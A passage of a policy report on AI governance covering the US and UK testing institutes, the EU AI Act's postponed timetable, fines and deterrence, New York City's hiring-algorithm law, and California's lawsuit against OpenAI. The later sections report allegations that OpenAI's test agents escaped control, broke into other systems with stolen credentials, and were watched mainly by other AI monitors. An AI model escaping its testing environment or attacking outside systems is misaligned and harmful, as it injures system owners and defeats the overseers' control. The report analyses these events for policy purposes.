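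The British institute's staff are also closer to decision-makers. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI. A former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British communications intelligence agency, became its interim director in September 2025, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre. These ties don't prove that its advice prevailed in any particular dispute. The British government has also had fewer occasions to overrule the institute's testers, because the companies that make the leading models are mostly American.

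Neither institute can force a company to hand over a model, repair a flaw or delay a release. The EU's AI Office does have legal powers over providers of the most powerful models. UK AISI's lack of such powers has mattered little so far because developers want its help. Its testers find weaknesses that others miss, which the companies can then fix before an attacker finds them. The arrangement is most likely to fail when a test threatens an expensive launch, because a company then has the most to lose by cooperating.

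### Whether the renaming mattered

People who think the renaming gutted the American institute can cite its mission statement. Lutnick dropped "safety" from the name, told the institute, a testing body, to oppose foreign regulation, and promised that the government would not regulate AI. According to Axios, observers expected a shift from safety to acceleration. In June 2026 the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, wrote more broadly that the "gutting of agencies" had undermined trust in the government's ability to oversee AI risks.

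MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes Brad Carson of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, who called the change "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carson added that lawmakers still had to provide enough resources and authority. Advocates who had fought for the institute had a reason to call its survival a success, but events over the next year mostly supported his view. CAISI assessed DeepSeek's models, continued its work with Scale and kept its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. When the White House became interested in testing in spring 2026, it already had an experienced team.

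The timing also suggests that the renaming did not cause the damage. CAISI's clearest losses came between April and June 2026, while its name and mission stayed the same. The White House removed a director, officials halted its reports, and the president gave the NSA the decision on which models are dangerous. The British institute, UK AISI, changed its name in much the same way and kept publishing. It says it also began new research with Google DeepMind on alignment, the problem of making models do what people intend.

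The staff and methods largely survived, but authority moved elsewhere. Anyone who sharply lowered their estimate of CAISI's value in June 2025 because of its new name would have been too pessimistic about its testing. Raising that estimate again in May 2026 because of the new agreements would have been too optimistic about what the testing would change. In 2025, Axios had suggested a better indicator, the resources the administration put into NIST. Funding was a warning sign, but it would not have predicted the halt to publication.

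The institutes' international network, which countries formed in 2024, has also changed its name, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that members had met in Seoul to continue work on common testing methods. The network has published lists of good practices and open questions in testing. Shared methods could let one country rely on another's results, which would help a centre as small as the American one. But each member still depends on its own government for money and permission to publish.

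## The delay between enactment and working rules

Even an agency with good staff and its own access to models can't enforce a rule before it takes effect. The implementation lag is the time between a law's enactment and the date when a requirement is in force and officials can enforce it. Legislators choose part of this lag. New York's RAISE Act gives developers until January 2027 to comply, and Colorado's legislators postponed their AI Act and then replaced it before its main duties began.

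The rest of the lag comes from work left to do after enactment. A statute usually leaves details to secondary rules, which officials write later. The EU AI Act, for example, requires some systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, which someone has to turn into a technical standard that engineers can test against. Governments must also choose an authority to supervise companies, and that authority has to recruit people who understand the technology. One late task can delay others, since inspectors can't learn to check a standard until it is written.

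### The EU AI Act's original and revised timetable

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but each of its duties applies from a later date. The longest waits were for "high-risk" systems, which could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, put the transition period for these systems at two or three years. In July 2026 the EU extended that period through the "digital omnibus on AI", a law that amends the Act.

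| Requirement | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| First bans on harmful uses | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Member states name their authorities; duties begin for providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission can enforce the duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
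| High-risk duties for listed uses, such as hiring and law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The lag grew from 24 months to 40 for the listed uses and from 36 months to 48 for products. The omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied.

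The postponement left in place the original dates for the AI Act's duties on the most powerful general-purpose models, and those duties matter most for catastrophic risk. The delay mostly affects people whom software might wrongly reject for a job or a loan, but it is still the best-documented recent case of an AI law falling behind its own timetable.

### Late standards

Companies don't have to follow the European standards for high-risk AI, but doing so makes it much easier to show that they comply with the AI Act. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, draft the standards at the European Commission's request. The Commission then checks each one against the Act, according to its *General FAQ*. If a standard passes, the Commission lists it in the EU's Official Journal, and authorities then assume that a company following it meets the legal requirements it covers (a "presumption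 of conformity"). Without a listed standard, each company has to work out and defend its own reading of the law.

JTC 21, the committee responsible for the standards, has existed since 2021. The Substack newsletter adamleonsmith attributes the delay to the complexity of the work, the standards bodies' limited resources and a timetable that was tight from the start. Consensus is also slow because JTC 21 is one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory. Some of the Act's requirements also had no counterpart in existing international work.

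In October 2025 the two organisations took emergency measures. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a small group of experts who would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The aim was to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. If a draft did well in its public consultation, the organisations would skip the usual formal vote and deal with any comments in the next version.

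The first standard came too late for the original deadline. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, records that CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and that it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October. If the high-risk duties had started on 2 August, companies would have had no listed standard to rely on. The standard covers quality management, meaning a company's internal procedures for developing and maintaining AI systems. A company could have excellent procedures and still sell a system that makes bad decisions. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says that "this standard changes everything", but also calls it one of the first building blocks, with risk management, cybersecurity and logging still to come.

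### Eight contact points out of 27

Each EU country needs two kinds of authority. A market surveillance authority checks AI systems already on sale, can demand documents and impose fines, and serves as the country's single contact point. A notifying authority approves the independent bodies that assess some high-risk systems before sale. Without a notifying authority, companies may have nobody in their own country to carry out the assessment.

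Member states had to designate all of these by 2 August 2025. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a note from the European Parliament's research service, reported that the Commission's list of contact points had only eight of 27 entries in March 2026, more than seven months after the deadline.

The list is only a rough indicator of preparation. A government may have chosen an authority without yet notifying the Commission, and a listed authority may have no one who can evaluate an AI system. But other evidence also points to slow preparation. *EU countries see no easy fix to AI governance coordination challenge* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported the same month that national governments were struggling with fragmented regulators and limited capacity. When the Commission announced the start of its own enforcement powers, it said that effective enforcement would also depend on member states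 properly designating their authorities, according to 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

### The case for the omnibus and the objections to it

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission published its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, which would have made the start date depend on whether the supporting material was ready. According to the law firm CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, duties for listed uses would have begun six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or guidance were available, and duties for products after twelve months. The dates in December 2027 and August 2028 were only the latest possible ones.

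SCL's *European Parliament agrees position on AI Act changes* (2026) reported in March that the Parliament preferred fixed dates because companies could plan for them. The final law has fixed dates, so nobody can postpone the duties just by working slowly on a standard, but the duties could start before the standards are complete.

The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists the official reasons. Standards, guidance and national authorities were all late, which made compliance more expensive than legislators had expected and threatened the orderly start of the rules. The preamble also includes the risk that member states would interpret the rules differently. These reasons are largely convincing, because no standard was in the Official Journal in August 2026 and most countries were missing from the list of contact points in March.

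*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, reports that civil society groups have urged EU leaders to back full enforcement of the Act. One objection to the postponement is that it rewards governments for being late. Member states missed their own deadline, then approved a law that cited the delay as a reason to relieve companies of their duties. Companies that had prepared for August 2026 gained no advantage over competitors that had waited, and both now have reason to expect another extension.

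The postponement was also broader than the reasons for it. It covers three whole sections of the Act, including an employer's duty to tell workers before using a high-risk system on them, which an employer can do without a technical standard.

Some effects of the delay could outlast it. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the new date, it can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. The original Act already exempted existing systems, but 16 more months allow many more systems to qualify. The effect depends on how often companies redesign their products. A company could sell the same hiring tool under the exemption for years if it leaves the design unchanged, but may soon lose the exemption if it updates the tool frequently.

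Besides weakening the law, the omnibus gave the EU's AI Office more responsibility for systems built on a provider's own general-purpose model, and it banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese news outlet Yicai. The omnibus's preamble calls on the Commission to give the AI Office enough permanent technical staff, but leaves the number to the normal budget process.

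### How American agencies carried out earlier mandates

Lawrence, Cui and Ho measured the lag more systematically for the United States in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023). They read two executive orders and one statute from 2019 and 2020 that told federal agencies how to promote, use and plan for AI, and listed line by line the 45 actions they required of agencies. In October and November 2022 they searched public sources for evidence that the agencies had taken those actions, giving them the benefit of the doubt where a requirement was vague.

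| Law | Implemented | Not implemented | Could not confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order on AI leadership (2019) | 39% | 4% | 57% |
| Executive order on trustworthy AI (2020) | 13% | 13% | 75% |
| AI in Government Act (2020) | 17% | 67% | 17% |
| All 45 requirements | 27% | 16% | 58% |

The paper's summary table swaps the headings "implemented" and "not implemented", as the text makes clear. The text also gives the number of implemented requirements as 11, but the percentages imply 12.

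The true completion rate could be much higher than 27%, because agencies may have done some of the work in the large "could not confirm" column without publishing it. But the statute's four requirements with deadlines were easy to check, and agencies missed every deadline. These requirements included guidance on buying and using AI, due in October 2021, and a new federal job category for AI specialists, due in July 2022.

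The 2019 order told the White House budget office to explain how agencies should approach AI regulation, after which agencies with regulatory powers would publish their own plans. The budget office issued its guidance about 16 months late, which delayed the agencies' plans. Those were due in May 2021, but by November 2022 only five of the 41 agencies that probably had to write one had done so. The Department of Energy's plan, which had "None" in every section, would count the same in a tally of published plans as the health department's, which listed 11 relevant statutes and four planned regulatory actions.

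Lawrence and colleagues blamed a shortage of expertise, leadership and staff. They cited an estimate that fewer than 2% of new machine-learning PhDs went into government in 2020, while 60% went into industry. They also blamed vague instructions. They had to guess which agencies the 2019 order covered, and when they asked a member of the responsible White House committee, they got no answer.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later reached a similar conclusion with better access, reviewing 23 agencies and interviewing officials. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reported that ten agencies had met all the AI requirements specific to them, twelve had met some, and one was exempt. The White House still had not told agencies which of them had to write regulatory plans. By May 2024, more than two and a half years after the deadline, the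 budget office had issued most of the guidance on buying and using AI, but the new job category did not yet exist.

Agencies did much better with the next set of requirements, from President Biden's 2023 order. *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025) found that 30 of 35 large agencies (86%) had published a compliance plan or a statement about their AI use within weeks of the deadline. It also cited a GAO review which found that agencies had fully implemented all 13 requirements GAO selected. The 86% isn't directly comparable with the earlier 12% because the two groups of agencies differ, but that difference can't easily explain such a large improvement. Wang and colleagues credit stronger leadership from the White House.

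The plans often lacked detail. Only nine of the 42 agencies that filed one explained how they would implement safeguards on generative AI. Most of the publicly named chief AI officers (89%) already had another major job. President Trump then revoked the underlying order in January 2025, the month the study came out.

His administration kept many of the safeguards in a new memorandum, which gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to apply them to high-impact AI or stop using it. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done and reported the results in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. Veterans Affairs had filled in the required fields for 90 systems and withdrawn or retired four others. The Energy Department and the Environmental Protection Agency had reclassified some systems as not high-impact, which exempted them. Reclassification may have been correct for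 an office assistant such as Microsoft's Copilot, but it also improves compliance figures without adding any safeguard. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had posted no update, although agencies had been working on similar requirements since March 2024.

These mandates concern the government's own use of AI, and a frontier safety law would face different obstacles. Still, a president has more control over federal agencies than any government has over private companies. If agencies take years to carry out their own government's orders, forecasts for laws that are harder to implement should allow for a long delay.

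### What a delay costs when the danger comes early

The cost of a delay depends on when the danger arises. In a simplified example, a law halves the risk of an AI catastrophe as soon as it takes effect and does nothing before then. The reduction over ten years is:

reduction in ten-year risk = 50% × share of the risk that falls after the law takes effect

If the law takes effect after three years and the risk is the same every year, 70% of the risk is still to come, and halving that removes 35% of the total. If two-thirds of the risk falls in the first three years, only a third is still to come, and halving that removes about 17% of the total. The table adds a case in which two-thirds of the risk falls in the last three years.

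| Law takes effect after | Risk spread evenly | Two-thirds in the first three years | Two-thirds in the last three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 year | 45% | 39% | 48% |
| 2 years | 40% | 28% | 45% |
| 3 years | 35% | 17% | 43% |

Each year of delay reduces the policy's benefit by five percentage points if the risk is spread evenly over time, about eleven if it comes early, and just over two if it comes late. The example leaves out companies changing their behaviour before they have to, which would make these losses smaller.

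AI has advanced quickly compared with these legal timetables. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no chapter on general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, *AI Act*, 2025). Legislators added one during negotiations, after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The EU's 16-month postponement is more than twice as long as the seven-month gap that CAISI's July 2026 assessment found between Chinese and American models.

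Rapid progress makes a three-year lag more harmful because dangerous abilities arrive sooner, but it doesn't establish that most of the risk comes early. If each generation of models is more dangerous than the last and safeguards don't catch up, the later years could be worse. The early case is more plausible if the danger is greatest just after models gain a new ability, before defenders have adapted. Nobody has good enough evidence to choose among the table's three columns, so a funder should check whether a grant looks worthwhile under each.

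### When waiting improves a rule

Defenders of delay can reply that a rushed rule may lock in a bad standard. The presumption of conformity makes this a real danger in Europe. Once a weak standard is cited in the Official Journal, a company that follows it has a strong legal defence, and companies that have built their procedures around it will resist changing it. The emergency measures of October 2025 increased the danger by letting CEN and CENELEC publish a standard before dealing with comments.

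Haste can also make it harder for outsiders to influence a standard. After questions about the standards bodies' transparency rules and the range of experts on JTC 21, the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions, received a complaint. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman asked the Commission for more openness (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

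Sometimes the science a rule depends on doesn't exist yet. *Position* (Reuel, Soder and colleagues, 2024) compared policy documents from the EU, the United States and China with the state of technical research. The AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to evaluate them by standardised, state-of-the-art methods, but the paper found no clear way to do this comprehensively and reliably. For many kinds of risk, there were no evaluations at all. The paper also warned that badly designed rules could fail to make products safe while favouring large companies that can afford the paperwork. Testing has improved since 2024, but if a legislature demands a test before anyone knows how to run it, companies will probably comply only on paper.

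The earlier example shows how much better a delayed rule has to be. Suppose legislators can have a rushed rule that cuts risk by 20% from the first day, or a careful one that cuts it by 50% after three years. If the risk is spread evenly over ten years, the careful rule cuts the total by 35%, compared with 20% for the rushed rule. If two-thirds of the risk comes in the first three years, the careful rule cuts the total by only 17%, so the rushed rule is slightly better. Starting with the rushed rule and replacing it with the careful one after three years is better than either alone, cutting the total by 41% if the risk is evenly spread and 30% if it comes early. The argument for waiting therefore depends heavily on whether legislators could replace a poor first rule.

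Disclosure duties are usually easier to replace than technical standards because companies don't have to design products around them. These duties can start early, and the disclosures can provide evidence for the standards that follow. A delay is most useful when a named body is already doing the missing work and is likely to finish before the delay ends. By that test, there is a reasonable case for postponing the EU's accuracy and cybersecurity requirements, provided that the remaining standards arrive.

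The new schedule is still tight in places, even with the extra time. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on how companies should monitor high-risk systems after sale, and the duties for listed uses begin only three months later. If that guidance or the main standards are late again, the EU will have to either enforce rules that companies don't know how to follow or postpone them a second time.

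## Enforcement and compliance

Once a rule applies, a company can still break it and take its chances with the regulator. The economist Gary Becker gave the standard account of this choice in *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which treats an offender as someone who compares the gain from an offence with the punishment they can expect. For a company that risks a fine:

expected fine = size of the fine × chance that officials catch the company and impose it

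If the company cares only about money, the rule deters it when the expected fine is larger than the gain from breaking the rule.

### One company and two maximum fines

A hypothetical AI company with $20 billion in annual revenue could earn an extra $50 million by skipping a promised safety test and releasing a model a month early. The maximum penalty under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation. Under the EU AI Act, the maximum for providers of general-purpose models is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For this company, that would be $600 million.

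| Chance of being caught and fined the maximum | Expected fine under SB 53 | Expected fine under the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $50,000 | $30 million |
| 10% | $100,000 | $60 million |
| 50% | $500,000 | $300 million |
| 100% | $1 million | $600 million |

In California, the company nets $49 million from a violation even if the state is certain to catch it. The maximum fine for one violation equals about 26 minutes of the company's revenue. The attorney general would have to prove 50 separate violations to cancel the gain. The EU's maximum fine deters the company once the chance of paying it exceeds about 8%.

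However, regulators rarely start with the maximum, and SB 53 scales its penalty to the severity of the violation. If the EU usually imposed a tenth of its maximum, the chance of a fine would have to exceed 83% to deter this company. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with less than €500 million in turnover. A start-up with €100 million in turnover could lose 15% of that to a fine.

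Becker's formula also treats a small chance of a large fine as equal to a large chance of a small one, but people don't seem to behave that way. Daniel Nagin's *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), a review of research on crime, concluded that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. Companies with legal departments may weigh penalties more rationally than individual offenders do, but a large fine that nobody expects to pay is unlikely to deter either group much.

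### New York City's hiring-algorithm law

New York City has tried to enforce an AI law for longer than California or the EU. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers who use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor check those tools every year for race and sex bias. Employers must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

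The city can fine an employer up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of using an unaudited tool counts as a separate violation, so an employer who used one for a year could owe about $546,000, more than half of SB 53's maximum fine for a single violation.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents, as a job applicant would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3.3%).

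Local Law 144 covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces a person's discretion, so it doesn't follow that about 95% of the employers were breaking the law. The city's detailed rules narrowed this to three cases: the employer relies only on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors. An employer whose recruiters consider a score alongside an interview and a CV can decide that the tool isn't covered, and doesn't have to tell anyone.

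A missing audit could therefore mean that the employer has no such tool, has one that falls outside the law's definition, or is breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Nobody can calculate a compliance rate without knowing how many employers use covered tools. The 18 audits would amount to 18% compliance if 100 of the 391 employers use them, but 90% if only 20 do.

Even the published audits are hard to interpret. Nearly all reported impact ratios above 0.8. An impact ratio is the rate at which a tool selects people from one group divided by the highest rate for any group, and a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination. The tools may be mostly fair, but employers with worse results also had an obvious reason to decide that Local Law 144 didn't apply to them. The law also doesn't require anyone to fix or stop using a biased tool.

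The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in two years. When the auditors made test calls to the city's 311 helpline to complain, staff sent 75% of them to the wrong place. The department had found one case of non-compliance among the 32 companies it reviewed, while the auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

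A complaint system works poorly for this law because applicants who never received a notice probably don't know that the employer used a tool. An employer with a 1% chance of paying the maximum fine for a full year faces an expected fine of about $5,500, which may well be less than an audit costs. Raising the fine tenfold would help less than hiring a few inspectors and requiring every employer to declare whether it uses such a tool.

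### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

SB 53 avoids part of New York City's problem. Only a few companies train models above the act's computing threshold, and most of them are publicly known, so a missing document is easier to interpret. The act also makes the commitments in a large developer's own safety framework enforceable.

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. The company promised to assess each new model for four dangers: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It would assign the model a risk tier from one to three for each danger, and each tier commits the company to particular safeguards.

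The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, alleges that OpenAI has since broken SB 53 at least three times. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. The models' system cards have no sections for the four dangers and don't mention the tiers.

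OpenAI answered that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under an older internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, and had rated Astra "critical" for cyberattacks, the policy's highest rating. OpenAI calls that framework the foundation of its approach and says the newer document explains how its practices fit particular legal requirements.

That defence is reasonable for cyberattacks, where OpenAI did the work and published an alarming result under another name. But it is a poor defence for loss of control, because the Preparedness Framework has no assessment of that danger, as the Midas Project points out. OpenAI chose the four categories itself. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI assigned the tiers and kept them private or never assigned them. It may have left required summaries out of its public reports if it did assign them, and it would have broken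 the framework itself if it did not.

The possible fine is small. The maximum would be $3 million if a court counted one violation per release, or $12 million if it counted every missing tier, four for each of three releases. Only the attorney general can seek the penalty, so the Midas Project can't take OpenAI to court under the act.

This was the second such dispute in the act's first year. In February, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied. Fortune suggested that the case might become the first test of the law (Nolan, 2026). Nine months later, the state sued OpenAI on different grounds.

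### California's lawsuit

In August 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack. On 30 September, his office served OpenAI with a subpoena for information. His office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) adds that it was also monitoring the wider AI industry's compliance with California law.

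California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of knowingly developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and of misleading the public about its precautions. It alleges that the July attack was foreseeable because OpenAI had removed protections from models it knew to be dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment, and that the company ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. According to the complaint's figures, reported in Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), about 700 agents carried out roughly 17,600 hostile actions over two and a half days.

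OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Radar Digital's *California sues OpenAI over safety failures in AI agent tests* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. If both figures are right and count the same kind of event, OpenAI had not publicly disclosed about two-thirds of them. Some may have been trivial, since an agent that briefly reaches a forbidden website and one that attacks a hospital could both count as a loss of control. SB 53 requires a report on a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the state had to ask OpenAI to learn about most of these cases.

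The complaint alleges that OpenAI refused to describe all the incidents it knew of and answered the state's subpoenas mainly with public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. These are one side's allegations in a lawsuit, but if they are true, they show a weakness in the simple formula for deterrence, because a company that expects a full answer to expose more violations has a reason to give a partial one and accept the consequences.

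### Why SB 53 is missing from the case

The complaint's title page cites two older parts of California law, the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code's public nuisance provisions. *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a summary of the complaint on the forum LessWrong, explains how the state uses them. The state doesn't sue under SB 53, although that law imposes duties closely related to some of the allegations.

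| Allegation | Ground in the lawsuit | Nearest duty in SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its models | Fraudulent practice under the Unfair Competition Law | Ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk |
| OpenAI developed dangerous models without matching safeguards | Unfair practice and public nuisance | Following the safeguards in its own framework |
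| OpenAI's agents broke into other people's systems, sometimes with stolen or false credentials | Fraudulent practice and public nuisance | Reporting the event, if it counts as a critical safety incident |

The omission matters because the Unfair Competition Law also lets the state sue over business practices that break some other law. SB 53 could have been that other law, but Vinyas's summary lists public nuisance instead. The state may have thought a violation of SB 53 too hard to prove, especially after its own emergency office said the July attack didn't meet the act's reporting threshold. It may also have wanted to keep an untested statute out of the case while the US Justice Department is looking for state AI laws to challenge. The attorney general could still ask to add a claim or bring a separate case.

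The lawsuit is therefore probably not a success for SB 53. California could have sued on the same grounds if Newsom had vetoed the act. The act's requirement to publish a safety framework doesn't seem to have been decisive either. The complaint alleges that OpenAI failed to set up the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework, which it first published in 2023, two years before SB 53 became law. The case is also unlikely to settle what the act requires, so other companies considering leaving out a risk assessment will know little more than OpenAI did about whether the act allows it.

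The older laws don't require 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and they let a court order OpenAI to change its practices. The state is asking for such an order, repayment of money gained through unfair competition, and up to $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI entities. The maximum penalties would total $400,000 if the court counts each of 80 losses of control as a violation, or $88 million if it counts each of the 17,600 hostile actions.

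Vinyas compares California's case with those of Florida, Texas and a group of eight states that sued on 14 October. Most of the other cases focus on ChatGPT users whom OpenAI allegedly deceived, while California treats the owners of the attacked systems and the wider public as the victims. Some of the other states ask for more specific remedies, such as a duty to disclose incidents or a halt to new models until outsiders have verified the safeguards. California's vaguer request leaves more for the court to decide.

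Garrett Baker, replying to Vinyas, thought the case would move too slowly to have any effect unless the state sought a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. This is a serious concern because developers release new models every few months. According to the complaint, OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models on 25 September, received the subpoena on 30 September, and ended the pause on 1 October.

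### The EU AI Office's powers and first requests

The European Commission has stronger legal tools than California. Since 2 August 2026 its AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. These powers apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, including OpenAI and Anthropic (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The AI Office can demand documents and information from a provider. If the answers are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a serious risk, it can require access to the model and evaluate it. The Commission can then order the provider to comply or reduce the risk, and can restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. It can also fine a provider for breaking the rules or for refusing a request for information, and the fine for refusing could be as large as the fine for the violation the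 provider wanted to hide. The power to fine refusals would have been useful to California.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after it gained these powers, according to Andreas Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in dealings with the office, describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative. In its requests, the office assumed that providers had used the preparation time to write their documentation, appoint an EU representative and either sign the EU's code of practice or find another way to meet its requirements. It asked providers of the most powerful models extra questions about their duties to assess and reduce serious risks.

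This was a quick start for a regulator, but a request for information doesn't show that anyone has broken a rule or changed a practice. Such a request could still matter for the dispute over OpenAI's risk tiers, because the four dangers in OpenAI's framework are the same four that signatories must assess under the EU's code of practice. The AI Office can therefore ask OpenAI for the loss-of-control assessments that the Midas Project couldn't find, and fine the company if it refuses.

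The AI Office has limited capacity. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the unit that evaluates models has 36 people. If they were split equally among ten developers, fewer than four people would have to keep up with each developer's several major releases a year. To get outside help, the AI Office has opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build products on other companies' models, and has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. Whistleblowers could help most, since they can tell a small team which documents to ask for.

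The EU's advantage in the deterrence table therefore depends on this unit. The imaginary company won't know how likely a fine is until the Commission has finished a few cases, and those first cases will probably influence its estimate more than the Act's maximum fine.

### Compliance and paper compliance

Paper compliance, in which a company writes the required documents but carries on as before, can produce the same files as real compliance. It is cheaper, and weak enforcement tends to favour it because officials and campaigners can spot a missing document much more easily than a missing practice. For example, the Midas Project only had to compare OpenAI's framework with its system cards to check OpenAI's documents, but it took an attack on another company and a state investigation to raise serious doubts about how OpenAI monitored its tests.

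Suppose a proper risk assessment would cost the imaginary company $5 million, and writing a document about it would cost another $50,000. The company has an 80% chance of receiving the maximum fine if it publishes nothing, but only a 5% chance if it publishes a document without doing the assessment.

| What the company does | Expected cost under SB 53 | Expected cost under the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
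| Publishes nothing | $800,000 | $480 million |
| Publishes a document without doing the assessment | $100,000 | $30.05 million |
| Does the assessment and publishes it | $5.05 million | $5.05 million |

Under SB 53, the empty document is by far the cheapest choice. Better detection alone wouldn't change this, since a $1 million fine costs less than the assessment even if the fine is certain. Under the EU's maximum fine, honest work is cheapest if an empty document has more than about a 1% chance of being punished. The example doesn't fit companies that test their models because they fear an accident or want to know what they have built. Still, it explains why a $1 million fine can lead a company to publish a document without doing the work it is supposed to describe.

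It is often hard to tell real compliance from compliance on paper. If OpenAI added a cyberattack tier to Astra's system card, its compliance would improve, but its practice might not change, because it has already tested Astra for that danger. Adding a tier for loss of control would mean more if OpenAI had to do a new assessment to assign it. An evaluator who only counted missing tiers would give both additions the same weight.

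Monitoring raises a similar difficulty. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, notes that METR has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they are testing, or on instructions in the models' prompts. A company that does this can truthfully write that it monitors every test, but the document alone doesn't show whether the monitor would detect a group of agents attacking another company.

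Officials therefore need some way to check the work itself, and California has built little of this so far. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes two auditing bills that Newsom signed in 2026. SB 813 creates a voluntary system of auditors with state credentials, and the criteria for choosing them are due by 1 May 2027. If someone sues a developer over harm from its AI, a court may consider an audit, but the audit doesn't settle whether the developer is liable. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register and meet independence standards from 2029. Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor.

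Mandatory audits would be a clear improvement if auditors could examine what matters. New York City's law requires an independent audit, but the auditor mainly calculates selection rates. A useful audit of a frontier developer would require access to internal test records and to staff who could contradict the company's account. The auditor would also need the power to report a serious failure to the state without the company's permission.

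## Summit declarations and voluntary commitments

Nobody can fine a government for ignoring a summit declaration or, in most cases, a company for breaking a voluntary commitment. By contrast, California's attorney general can ask a court to impose a fine, though the maximum of $1 million is small. Governments and AI companies have signed several declarations and voluntary commitments since 2023, and campaigners have often counted them as progress.

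A summit declaration is a political statement that parliaments don't ratify and courts can't enforce. A new government can drop it without formally withdrawing. Breaking a public promise can still have legal consequences for a company, because a court may find that it misled the public. California's lawsuit against OpenAI partly relies on this argument, though it concerns the company's own statements and not a summit text. Legislators can also turn a promise into a legal duty, as California's did in SB 53 with the safety frameworks that companies had promised at Seoul in 2024.

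### From Bletchley to the Paris Call

To check whether signatories have kept a promise, outsiders need to know who must do what, by when, and how to measure it. The texts below differ on these points, but none sets a penalty for failure.

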